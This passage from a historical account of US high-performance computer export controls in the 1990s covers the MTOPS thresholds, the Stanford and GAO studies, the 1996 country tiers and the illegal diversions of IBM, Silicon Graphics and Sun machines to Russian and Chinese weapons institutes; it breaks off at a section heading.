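The computing power needed for a problem of fixed size falls over time as programmers find better methods, but the power engineers use tends to rise because they buy faster computers when they can. Goodman and colleagues illustrated the difference with the F-22 fighter. Its designers used a two-processor Cray Y-MP rated at 958 MTOPS, mainly because long calculations on a slower computer would have left expensive staff and facilities idle. They could probably have used an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on the same type of mainframe, and its senior scientists estimated that a VAX rated at 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough.

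The study is inconsistent about the F-22, because it also states that less capable equipment could not have run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all, which seems to contradict the estimate for the IBM. The conclusion for export controls is the same either way, because even the Cray was far below the lower bound. By 1995 a country that wanted to design such an aircraft could get a fast enough computer, but it would still need the advanced materials, factories and engineers.

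About two-thirds of the research and design work, like the design of the F-22, could run on computers whose export could not be controlled. The study reached the same conclusion about codebreaking and the basic design of nuclear weapons, the traditional reasons for the controls, and said that neither could still justify them. Elsewhere it was more cautious about nuclear weapons, saying that controls could still slow a country that already had a bomb and wanted a better one, or that needed simulations to check its stockpile. The Energy Department's 1998 finding that China stood to gain most from faster computers supports this narrower claim.

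Above the lower bound, the study found a group of research and design applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations starting at about 10,000. For example, 7,400 might be barely enough for an infrared system that warned a ship of low-flying cruise missiles. Weather forecasting was in the higher group because armies and air forces need more detail than civilians do. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast with points 120 kilometres apart, but a tactical forecast with points 45 kilometres apart needed more than 10,000. Many operational computers also had to fit inside an aircraft or a ship, which had no room for a stack of workstations.

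The authors accepted that some of these American figures would be lower for scientists who had learned to make do with poor computers, but had no good way to measure the difference in Russia or China.

### Where the threshold could go

At least 250 of the world's 500 fastest computer installations in June 1995 were above the lower bound, as were some important applications. The study concluded that the premises still held, though less strongly than in the Cold War. It assessed four possible threshold ranges rather than recommending a single threshold.

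| Threshold (MTOPS) | Assessment by Goodman and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 4,200 to 5,000 | Controls everything that can be controlled, but goes out of date in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | Gives up very few more applications and lasts through 1996 |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | Gives up several radar, sonar and missile-warning applications for little economic gain |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | Also gives up military weather forecasting, processing of radar images on drones and simulation of nuclear blasts |

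The case for a limit of 7,000 MTOPS rested on what the machines just below it could do and how soon they would spread. Companies had sold only a few dozen computers between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, at several million dollars each, so decontrolling them would bring little business at first. But the authors expected similar machines to cost less than a million dollars within one to three years. The government largely followed this reasoning in January 1996, when it set a 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

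The lower bound was forecast to reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, passing the start of the 7,000 group, and more than 16,000 by 2000, passing the applications between 10,000 and 15,000 as well. Controls could then no longer keep the computers needed for those applications from anyone, and regulators would have to stop trying to restrict them.

The upper bound would then rise, because it was set by the least demanding application still above the lower bound. Once uncontrollable computers could run that application, the next one up took its place. After 2000 that might be research on advanced underwater sensors, which needed at least 20,000 MTOPS. The method would therefore keep producing a valid threshold, even if controls protected less each time. It would fail only if no important application remained out of reach, or if the fastest computers on the market were hardly faster than the uncontrollable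 ones.

The authors saw this weakness. They wrote that the policy could remain viable while its "scope of effectiveness" shrank, and recommended reviewing it at least once a year. They also wanted the government to list the applications it was trying to protect and remove any that an adversary could run on uncontrollable computers at a similar cost. A licensing rule could then consider memory, network speed and physical size as well as MTOPS. This approach would have made the purpose of each control easier to check, but it required far better data than the Defense Department had.

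### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with a new colleague, Patrick Homer, and finished in April 1998. Their *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) examined whether the premises still held and which thresholds would satisfy them. It concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

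The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the licensing system, summarised the technical findings when it released the study. Better microprocessors had made fast computers cheaper and smaller. Improved connections between processors had brought more products onto the market, and more open designs had made the machines easier to expand. Buyers could find new and used models through mail order and independent dealers.

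The authors also had trouble finding applications that strongly satisfied all three premises at once: that the application was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue it, and that controls on computers could severely hold it back. Examples from the 1995 study show why this was difficult. Many governments want to break codes, but ordinary computers can do much of the work. Simulating the safety and reliability of an ageing nuclear stockpile requires the fastest machines, but the authors had doubted that adversaries would worry about it as much as the United States did.

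Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's most practical proposal was that officials should review expandable computers at the highest performance they could reach. Exporters at the time rated a machine as they shipped it. In a shared-memory computer built from the hypothetical processor used earlier to explain CTP, the first processor counts for 287.5 MTOPS and each further one adds 250. A machine with two processors therefore rates 537.5 MTOPS, but if the cabinet has room for 18, the owner could raise it to 4,537.5. Under the proposal, officials would review the sale at the higher figure, so a buyer would gain nothing by importing a small machine and expanding it in secret.

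This would have closed one loophole but placed some burden on honest customers, many of whom bought small versions and never expanded them to full capacity. It would not have stopped buyers from reselling their computers or connecting several separate ones.

When it released the study, the Bureau of Export Administration claimed that events had proved the 1995 predictions correct. It described the prediction as saying that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the 1995 study claimed that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that the limit would reach about 7,500, so the spread of 2,000-MTOPS machines does not confirm it.

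### GAO's objections and the replies

In September 1998 GAO reported that the first Stanford study was a key element in the decision to relax the rules and had two serious limitations. It gave no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and it did not assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes, although Commerce and Defense had asked for that assessment.

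GAO found the criteria for controllability too vague. The Stanford study estimated that a company would lose track of its machines once they numbered somewhere between 200 and several thousand, a range that could support almost any conclusion. The study also called the cost of tighter controls intolerable without calculating it, and assumed that American computers would leak to countries of concern without measuring how many did. GAO wanted data, an estimate of enforcement costs and a comparison with other ways of extending the controls. It pointed out that the researchers' own 1998 proposal would make some of these "uncontrollable" machines controllable again.

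GAO's export figures allow a rough check. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 2,310 computers rated between 2,000 and 3,000 MTOPS, 1,060 between 3,000 and 5,000, and 268 between 5,000 and 7,000. Tracking 268 machines sounds feasible, but more might end up above 5,000 because owners could expand many of the smaller ones. The figures also leave out computers sold within the United States.

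GAO also found that foreign companies offered little competition. American subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, and Japan and Germany had similar controls of their own. This weakens any claim that China could have bought from non-American suppliers. But the Stanford argument was mostly about the resale of American computers. Nearly three-quarters of the exported machines went to close allies, and British and German officials did not enforce American restrictions on reselling computers exported without a licence. GAO could not establish whether any had been improperly resold. Much of the disagreement depended on how many computers leaked this way, and neither side had good evidence about it.

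The objection about foreign military use was harder to answer. The study's principal author told GAO that the team could not assess such use because the US government did not gather the data systematically, though the 1995 text had recommended collecting it. In 1998 the researchers were still complaining that the government provided little information on which countries could pursue which applications. The government therefore relaxed the rules without knowing how foreign militaries might use the computers.

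Defense replied that the Stanford study was only one of many sources for the decision, and that the department had considered the security risks in 1995. GAO examined the four sources the agencies identified and found that officials had consistently cited only the Stanford study. Defense produced no new documents showing how it had weighed the risks. Commerce argued that tens of thousands or even millions of computers were already in use worldwide, and that controls would prevent diversion only if the government set them at a level it could enforce. GAO agreed that larger numbers made control harder, but said Commerce had offered no evidence that so many high-performance machines were in use.

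In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings, said his team had examined how the government reached its decision and whether it had enough information. GAO did not claim to know the right threshold. Johnson also accepted that many modern American weapons might have been designed on less powerful computers, as the F-22 example suggests. So his criticism could be valid even if the Stanford estimate was roughly right.

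The government did not follow the study consistently. The 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers in China and Russia was at most half the level the authors considered controllable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

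## The four country tiers of 1996

The limits of 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS were part of a larger scheme that President Clinton announced in October 1995. It put every country into one of four tiers, each with its own threshold. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains the full rule, which took effect on 22 January. Officials also deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations, so a computer's legal status now depended on its destination as well as its speed.

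The administration wanted thresholds that would work for 18 to 24 months, but it did not change them for three and a half years.

### How the rule sorted a sale

The country totals below come from GAO, and the licensing policies from the rule.

| Tier | Countries | Computers that needed a licence | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | None | Not applicable |
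| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Brazil, Poland, South Africa and Hong Kong | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related users, above 7,000 for everyone else | Case by case for military and weapons-related users, generally approve for others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Nearly all (from 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria) | Generally deny |

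An exporter applied the rule in four steps:

1. Calculate the computer's MTOPS rating. At 2,000 or below, the computer could go to any country outside tier 4 without a licence.
2. Find the tier of the country where the customer would use it.
3. Compare the rating with that tier's threshold. For tiers 1 and 2, this settled the matter.
4. For a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to tier 3, decide whether the buyer or the intended use was military, or connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. If so, apply for a licence.

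A company that needed no licence shipped under a general authorisation, which soon became a licence exception. The company had to record the date, the price, the computer's speed and purpose, and the names and addresses of the final user and every reseller. The buyer could not resell the computer without permission or let citizens of tier 4 countries use it. Companies also could not use the exception to ship parts that they knew would take a computer past the limit. The government could still block the sale of a computer of any speed if it learned of a link to weapons proliferation.

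### Where each country went

Officials placed countries by six criteria, which GAO listed:

- evidence of weapons programmes or other military activity that worried the United States
- membership of non-proliferation and export control agreements, or adherence to them
- the quality of the country's own export controls, including the risk of diversion
- overall relations with the United States
- United Nations sanctions
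- the country's licensing history

Some of these criteria concern what a government might do with a computer, and others concern whether the computer would stay in the country. A friendly state could therefore be placed in a strict tier. Israel, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in tier 3, while Burma and Zaire were in tier 2 and could buy faster machines without a licence. Laos appears in both the tier 2 and tier 3 lists, presumably by mistake.

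The National Security Council refused to give GAO the analysis behind the final decision, which makes it hard to check how officials weighed the criteria. The criteria described countries in general terms and did not require anyone to work out what a 5,000-MTOPS computer would add to a particular weapons programme. A former Pentagon official responsible for counterproliferation told GAO that nobody had asked the Defense Department for a threat assessment, so it had not done one.

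### A 5,000-MTOPS server for a Chinese institute

Suppose in 1996 an American company received an order for a 5,000-MTOPS server from an institute in Beijing that said it studied new materials. China was in tier 3 and the server's performance was between the two limits, so the company had to decide what kind of customer the institute was.

If the company concluded that the institute was civilian, it could ship the server at once and file the record. If it concluded that the institute worked for the army or on missiles, it had to apply for a licence. Officials would then consider the institute's activities, China's part in weapons proliferation, its ties to other countries of concern, and whether the server would have one purpose or several.

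The rule was hard to apply to an institute that did both civilian and military work, or that belonged to a military organisation under a civilian name. It forbade unlicensed sales to "known" military users, so a company that had found nothing suspicious could go ahead. A company with doubts could ask the Commerce Department, which had published a guide to warning signs and offered to research customers. But the company had to become suspicious first, and it might lose the sale if it did.

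In an example in the rule, the Bureau of Export Administration explains that a company may send a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to India without an individual licence if the workstation is for "a civil end-user and end-use". The example assumes that the user and use are civil, which a real exporter would have to establish.

Whether the company needed a licence depended on the computer's speed, the buyer and the country. A 1,900-MTOPS server would not have triggered the computer licence requirement, despite the institute's military connections. An 8,000-MTOPS server would have needed a licence even if the buyer were a university with no military links, although officials would probably have approved it. If the institute had been in Hong Kong, the company could have sold it the 5,000-MTOPS server without deciding whether the institute was military, because the tier 2 threshold was the same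 for military and civilian buyers.

Hong Kong stayed in tier 2 after Britain returned it to China in July 1997. American companies exported 82 high-performance computers there in fiscal years 1996 and 1997, and 77 to mainland China. GAO combined the two totals to illustrate the risk if Hong Kong's export controls lost their independence. The State Department objected that American law treated Hong Kong as a separate trading territory.

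### Fewer licences and more exports

While approved licences fell from 395 to 42 between fiscal years 1995 and 1997, exports rose elevenfold, according to GAO.

| Fiscal year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115 | 7 | 1 | 123 |
| 1995 | 231 | 45 | 25 | 301 |
| 1996 | 594 | 161 | 60 | 815 |
| 1997 | 2,398 | 761 | 171 | 3,330 |

GAO acknowledged that the new rule was not the only cause. Computers were also getting faster, so each year more ordinary models exceeded 2,000 MTOPS and entered the count. The comparison is also inexact because the figures for 1994 and 1995 cover licensed machines above 1,500 MTOPS.

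The more direct reason for the fall in licences was that almost 96 percent of the machines exported in the first two years went out under an exception. For those machines, only the exporting company checked the customer beforehand. None of the 77 computers that went to China had an individual licence, so the exporters had evidently treated every buyer there as civilian. By contrast, 18 of the 48 that went to Israel had licences.

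The government relied on company records, which were often incomplete, to see where the machines had gone. One company reported a single reseller, although its staff told GAO that it used several and that some of them sold to customers it could not identify. Another listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". Companies could get better records by demanding them, as a third did through contracts that required its resellers to name the final customer and supply a statement of use.

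### The arguments over the change

The administration mainly argued that it could not control every fast computer and should concentrate on dangerous customers. Close allies bought most of the exported machines, and requiring a licence for each would have had officials reviewing sales to German companies and Japanese universities. Commerce called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War", and the Stanford estimates of what could be controlled gave it a technical reason to raise the limits.

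The computer industry had a commercial reason to want the change, but it also made a security argument. The American armed forces depended on the same companies for computers, and those companies needed export income. Preserving the industry was one of the rule's stated goals. The new records required under the rule were also meant to help the government track global sales and learn how countries might use fast computers for military work, but incomplete reports from resellers made the records less useful.

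Critics accepted that a sale to Germany deserved less attention than one to China. They objected most strongly to the dual threshold in tier 3, because exporters knew less than the government about their customers and had a financial interest in how those customers were classified. Some industry officials agreed that companies lacked the necessary information. The guide and the offer of advice helped with obvious cases, but neither gave companies access to secret intelligence.

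Officials also disagreed about how easily buyers could get such computers elsewhere. GAO had found little foreign competition, and ACDA, the arms control agency, added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. On that view, loosening the rules could increase foreign availability, which could then be used to justify loosening them again. Commerce could reply that refusing further exports would not bring back the computers already abroad.

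Neither side had shown how much damage the computers exported without licenses had done. Critics could name questionable buyers, but usually not a weapon that an exported computer had improved, and the administration had not studied the damage.

### Congress requires notice

Congress acted after American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without licences. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which Clinton signed on 18 November 1997, kept the tiers but took the final decision on many tier 3 sales away from exporters. Starting in February 1998, exporters had to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS.

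The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reproduces the act, which required an exporter to apply for a licence if any one of five agencies objected, much as a single member's objection could block an exception in COCOM. Sales to known military customers did not go through this stage because they already needed a licence.

In the Beijing institute example, the company would still have formed its own view of the customer, but the agencies would then have had ten days to correct it. The government could use what it knew without disclosing it to the company beforehand.

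Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project had estimated that there would be only two notifications a week. There were about 16 a week in the first 13 months, which was still manageable for five agencies if most cases were simple.

The act also made the controls slower to relax. The President could raise the 2,000-MTOPS notification level, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress in writing. His report had to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect of those uses on American security. He also had to give Congress 120 days' notice before moving a country out of tier 3.

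McLoughlin and Fergusson are wrong that the 106th Congress passed the law partly in response to the Cox Committee's report on technology transfer to China. The House created that committee in 1998, and the committee published its report in May 1999, well after Clinton had signed the act. They may have confused the original law with an amendment of October 1999, which the 106th Congress did pass and which appears in the official note to the US Code on govinfo.

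### The 938 notices

GAO examined the 938 notices that companies submitted between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead without a licence and required a licence application for 101. Commerce returned the other nine notices, mostly because they were incomplete or the sale needed a licence anyway.

| Destination | Notices | Cleared | Licence required |
|---|---|---|---|
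| China | 503 | 442 | 59 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 |
| All countries | 938 | 828 | 101 |

ACDA objected to 59 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14, Commerce to 3 and Energy to none. Some sales drew objections from more than one agency, but agencies often stayed silent once another had objected, so these numbers do not measure how worried each agency was.

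Twenty-nine of ACDA's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications customers. Its officials believed that these organisations had close ties to the army, which could use the computers for command and control. Exporters had lacked this kind of information. The 21 Indian cases are weaker evidence of that gap, because most of those objections followed from the sanctions that Clinton imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998, and companies could have learned about those sanctions from the press.

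State opposed two sales to Chinese public security organisations on human rights grounds. Commerce disputed that these were valid grounds, since the National Security Council had told agencies in its guidance to say whether a sale risked diversion to military or weapons-related use.

Commerce approved 16 of the 101 resulting applications and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters had failed to supply further information within 30 days, and some customers had cancelled. Other exporters had replaced the order with a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a licence. The procedure stopped about nine percent of the proposed sales in their original form, but some of those buyers still got an American computer.

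GAO also found nine proposed sales to customers that had bought high-performance computers without a licence before the act. Four were in China, four in India and one in Israel. Agencies objected to all nine, and Commerce approved only one. Commerce argued that the nine cases amounted to just 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the share was small but thought the cases showed that the procedure could identify suspect buyers. Sanctions again decided the Indian cases, so the objections do not prove that the earlier exporters had misjudged all of these customers.

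At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker defended the notice requirement by pointing out that more than ten percent of notices had led to a demand for a licence. That supports letting the agencies review each sale, though an objection meant that an agency saw a risk and did not prove that the buyer was making weapons.

Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China, according to GAO. Only 141 needed a licence. Companies did not necessarily ship every computer that was approved.

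Clinton first used the procedure for raising the notification level in July 1999. GAO concluded that his report covered foreign supply and military uses but discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of the effect on American security. The new level still took effect after the six-month wait.

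## Diversion to Russian and Chinese weapons institutes

Within about 14 months of the new rules, American computers had reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute without licences. The checks on customers failed differently each time. IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew who its customer was and concealed this. Silicon Graphics said it had not recognised the name of a weapons laboratory. A Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to one Chinese institute, but the computer went to another.

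Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran both laboratories, was open about wanting American computers. Johnston writes that the ministry argued it needed them to keep its warheads safe and reliable once the test ban treaty had ended explosive testing, while American critics feared it would use them to design new warheads. In late 1996 the Clinton administration refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licences to sell computers to the ministry's laboratories.

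### The IBM computers at Arzamas-16

Arzamas-16, in the closed city of Sarov, designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. IBM East Europe/Asia, the company's Moscow subsidiary, began negotiating with the laboratory's agent in early 1995 and knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. The Justice Department's statement, in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), gives the sequence:

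- February 1996: IBM asks the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. It also needs a German licence, because it plans to ship from Germany.
- May 1996: Germany refuses. At about the same time the subsidiary opens separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's agent, about a network of RS/6000 computers. It arranges for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government site.
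- September 1996: The subsidiary sells Ofort 16 computers and two high-speed switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million.
- Early October 1996: Trucks take the computers from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16.
- Mid-October 1996: The Commerce Department tells IBM that it will not grant the original licence for the time being.
- November 1996: An employee of the subsidiary helps to install the 16 computers. Ofort orders one more, a larger model costing about $600,000.
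- February 1997: The last computer leaves the Netherlands for Arzamas-16.

Some accounts mention 16 computers and others 17 because the first shipment contained 16 and a later order brought the total to 17. The subsidiary also pleaded guilty to 17 counts, apparently one for each machine.

*IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that, according to court papers, the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil-field research. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. A Commerce official told Miller that the subsidiary had hidden the sales after failing to get a licence. Given the dates, this account fits only the German refusal, because Washington answered after the first trucks had left.

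The Justice Department gave no MTOPS rating for any of the 17 computers. John Pike, a defence analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called them powerful but nowhere near the best supercomputers. The first 16 cost less than $100,000 each, including the switches. Their speed made little difference to the case, because an exporter needed a licence for any computer that it knew would help develop nuclear explosives.

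The sale became public on 27 October 1997, when the New York Times reported it and said a grand jury was investigating. A State Department spokesman corroborated the report, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). The subsidiary pleaded guilty on 31 July 1998. It paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000, together about four times the $2.1 million it had received for the computers. The Commerce Department also banned it from exporting for two years but suspended the ban on condition that it avoided nuclear and military customers.

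Russia maintained that it had bought the machines legally and would not send them back. After two years of talks, it agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. The two governments announced the move in September 1999, and the centre opened the next month. By then the laboratory had kept the computers for about three years, and the new centre was in the same town, Sarov. Arms Control Today and McLoughlin and Fergusson both describe a transfer of 16 machines, which leaves the seventeenth unexplained.

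Arzamas-16 also received computers from a source other than IBM's subsidiary. In 2002 a Texas company agreed to pay $40,000 for sending computers there from Germany in 1996, according to *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002). A Russian citizen, Alexander Zisman, agreed to pay $20,000 for arranging to transport one shipment through the Netherlands. The computers were made outside the United States, but American export rules still applied to them.

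### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main nuclear weapons laboratory, in the autumn of 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Press reports put their performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for unlicensed sales to military users in Russia. GAO later estimated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, by joining them.

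The computers went directly to the laboratory under its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. The Bureau of Export Administration charged that Silicon Graphics had used the general authorisation for computers that needed no individual licence, although this sale needed one.

Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed the purchase, saying that the computers were for Chelyabinsk-70 and were ten times faster than anything Russia had had before. Johnston dates the announcement to February 1997, but the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*, the text of Gary Milhollin's testimony to Congress, puts it in January. January is more likely, because Silicon Graphics (1997) stated on 18 February that it had been working with the Commerce Department on the case for a month.

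Edward McCracken, the chairman of Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told the company that the computers were for environmental science. He admitted "serious judgmental errors" and said people in Silicon Valley had been naive not to recognise the institute's name. Another manager said the company had not known that the buyer belonged to the atomic energy ministry. Yet the Commerce Department's own 1995 directory of Russian defence businesses listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design centre, as did the institute's website. Milhollin told Congress that the new rules had created a "dishonor system", in which exporters made money by not checking their buyers.

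Silicon Graphics may simply have been careless, but the rules left the decision to a company that either did not check a government directory or ignored it. The agencies that reviewed sales under the 1997 law would almost certainly have recognised the laboratory.

The legal case took more than six years. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in January 2003, according to a Commerce Department summary of its cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported a criminal fine of $1 million. A civil penalty of $182,000 also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The company's fine was much smaller than IBM's, although both companies had supplied a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs.

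In February 1997 a Silicon Graphics executive also acknowledged an unlicensed sale to China the previous spring. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* identified the buyer as a missile site. The computer was about twice as powerful as the one sold to Russia.

### The Sun computer in Changsha

In December 1996 Automated Systems, a Hong Kong company that resold Sun's products, sold a computer to a parallel-computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer changed owners before delivery, and in March 1997 it went directly to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, in the southern province of Hunan.

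The House committee under Christopher Cox, which reconstructed the case two years later, called the machine a high-performance computer but gave no rating. Under the American definition of the time, the term meant a computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Unlicensed sales of such a computer were legal if the user was civilian, and the dealer told Sun in June 1997 that the Changsha institute taught students under the education ministry. The dealer also placed the institute in "Wuhan Province", which does not exist; Wuhan is a city in a different province from Changsha.

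Frank Deliberti, a Commerce enforcement official, had meanwhile asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute. He passed what he learned to Sun, which tried to get the computer back. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military links. It then told the embassy that the Changsha institute did not exist and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which belonged to the government's defence technology commission. The ministry also said that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The two accounts give different names for the buyer, but in both the end user is military.

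The computer returned to the United States on 6 November 1997, although the Chinese government refused to help and called the affair a misunderstanding between private companies. The Changsha case was the US government's best result of the three cases because an official asked a question early and the manufacturer cooperated.

The 1996 rules made it easier for an honest company to make a mistake, but some companies had been willing to break the older rules too. In 1992, when even much slower computers needed a licence, a small Texas firm called New World Transtechnology exported computers to a Chinese factory that made nuclear equipment, then tried to send another through Hong Kong. A court fined it $10,000. Digital Creations, a New Jersey company, later paid $800,000 for sending a single DEC computer to China without a licence.

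### The Cox Committee on China's computers

The Cox Committee first investigated whether American companies had passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets, then widened its inquiry to computers.

The committee concluded that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. It reached that total by adding four figures:

| Exports to China | Computers |
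|---|---|
| Without a licence, 1996 | 23 |
| Without a licence, 1997 | 123 |
| Planned sales, January to September 1998 | 434 |
| With a licence, 1994 to 1998 | 23 |
| **Total** | **603** |

The total is an upper estimate. Exporters had told the government they intended to sell the 434 computers, but some of those sales probably fell through. A few of the licensed machines may also have arrived before 1996. Even so, GAO's later count of approved exports confirmed the growth. Most of the computers were fairly modest, with about 77 percent rated below 4,000 MTOPS.

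The committee's judgment about weapons is harder to assess. In its summary, the committee said that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but did not say they were American. In the body of the report, it judged that China was almost certain to use American ones for this work. It based the second claim mainly on China's motives for simulating explosions, since China had signed the test ban and, in the committee's view, had stolen American warhead designs. The committee also found that Chinese organisations working on missiles, submarines and military aircraft had bought American computers.

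None of this establishes what the machines calculated. The committee acknowledged that the United States had no way to find out, and that it had little information about China's military use of computers in general. An institute that designs missiles may also do civilian work. The full report, which remains classified, may contain evidence that the public version omits.

The committee also wrote that a complete three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion needed at least one million MTOPS. The fastest American computers exported to China by then were two machines of roughly 10,000 MTOPS, about a hundredth of that. They fell well short of even the Stanford researchers' much lower estimate for three-dimensional modelling. Computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could run simpler two-dimensional models, which might have helped China to adapt a design it had already tested or stolen, though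 the committee admitted that it could not say how much.

It also found a gap in the controls on foreign use of computers that were never shipped abroad. American rules treated a foreign visitor's use of controlled technology as an export to the visitor's country, but Commerce officials could not recall any licence applications from the nuclear weapons laboratories for foreign users of their computers. The laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, and at least one let foreigners use a computer well above the licensing threshold. Remote access from China over the internet raised the same problem.

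The committee recommended a yearly intelligence assessment of computer exports to China and tests of how well exported models could work together in clusters. It also wanted the United States to press other manufacturing countries for similar rules, and to lower the performance limits on exports to China if China kept refusing proper inspections.

The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should be for commercial use only and that American officials needed to visit licensed computers. But it rejected two of the committee's assumptions about those visits, arguing that no country would agree to inspections without notice and that visiting every computer would waste effort on buyers whose business was harmless or whom officials had already checked. McLoughlin and Fergusson call the committee's report important but controversial.

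### What a visit could establish

The 1997 law required the Commerce Department to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm the machine's location, for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country. GAO found that embassy staff had checked only 20 computers worldwide in the previous three years, and that special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997. Exporters planned to sell China more than ten times that many computers in the first nine months of 1998.

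Such a visit would have revealed a diversion in only one of the Russian and Chinese cases. In the Sun case, an inspector at the Academy's institute would have discovered that the computer was missing. At Chelyabinsk-70, an inspector would have found the Silicon Graphics computers where the company had sent them. The mistake was selling to that customer, which only a check before shipment could have prevented. IBM's subsidiary had avoided the licensing system, so officials had no record that would have led them to inspect Arzamas-16.

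Even when officials completed a visit, they could not tell from it what the buyer computed, and they had no special training in computers. Safeguard plans provided for log reviews and short-notice inspections, but Commerce told GAO that it no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computer remotely. It regarded these tasks as the exporter's responsibility.

In 1994 American developers had several automatic alternatives at an advanced stage: an operating system that would run only approved programs, a sealed recorder like the black box in an aircraft, and software that the manufacturer had to renew to keep the computer running. None had proved cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat. A 1996 RAND study considered electronic tags that could report an exported machine's location by satellite. It warned that every seller would have to use them, because buyers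 would otherwise choose untagged machines.

Britain, France and Germany also restricted American inspectors, carrying out the checks themselves and sending Washington the results. China had refused inspections since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. A January 1998 report by Republican senators found that no supercomputer exported to China had been checked before or after delivery.

China agreed to visits in June 1998, but the Cox Committee considered the terms so restrictive that it called the agreement useless. China did not have to accept American requests for a check, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and the check had to take place within six months of the computer's arrival. A Commerce official said that the American commercial attaché was present at the checks, while the committee said that Americans could attend only by invitation.

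The agreement also did not cover computers that had arrived before 26 June 1998, or those sold to civilian buyers under the licence exception, which made up the great majority. By mid-November Commerce had completed one check in China and had another pending. It planned to require exporters to obtain certificates from the Chinese government so that more computers would qualify, but the Chinese office responsible had a staff of five.

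In October 1999 Congress told the President to seek a more open system from China. It also tied the inspection requirement to the notification threshold, so fewer new sales would need an inspection each time the threshold rose. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that a backlog of about 700 inspections remained. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. China had refused access to some of the advanced computers with potential military uses.

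## How ordinary processors and clusters overtook the thresholds

Washington kept raising the speed limit, so some exported computers were no longer fast enough to need inspection. Between 1996 and 2002, the speed above which a sale to a civilian buyer in China needed an American licence rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Officials mostly explained that ordinary machines had reached the old limit or soon would. Engineers could also link uncontrolled machines into clusters that exceeded the limit. GAO agreed that clusters had undermined the controls, but it found much weaker evidence that the fastest single machines were spreading.

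### The limits and the machines behind them

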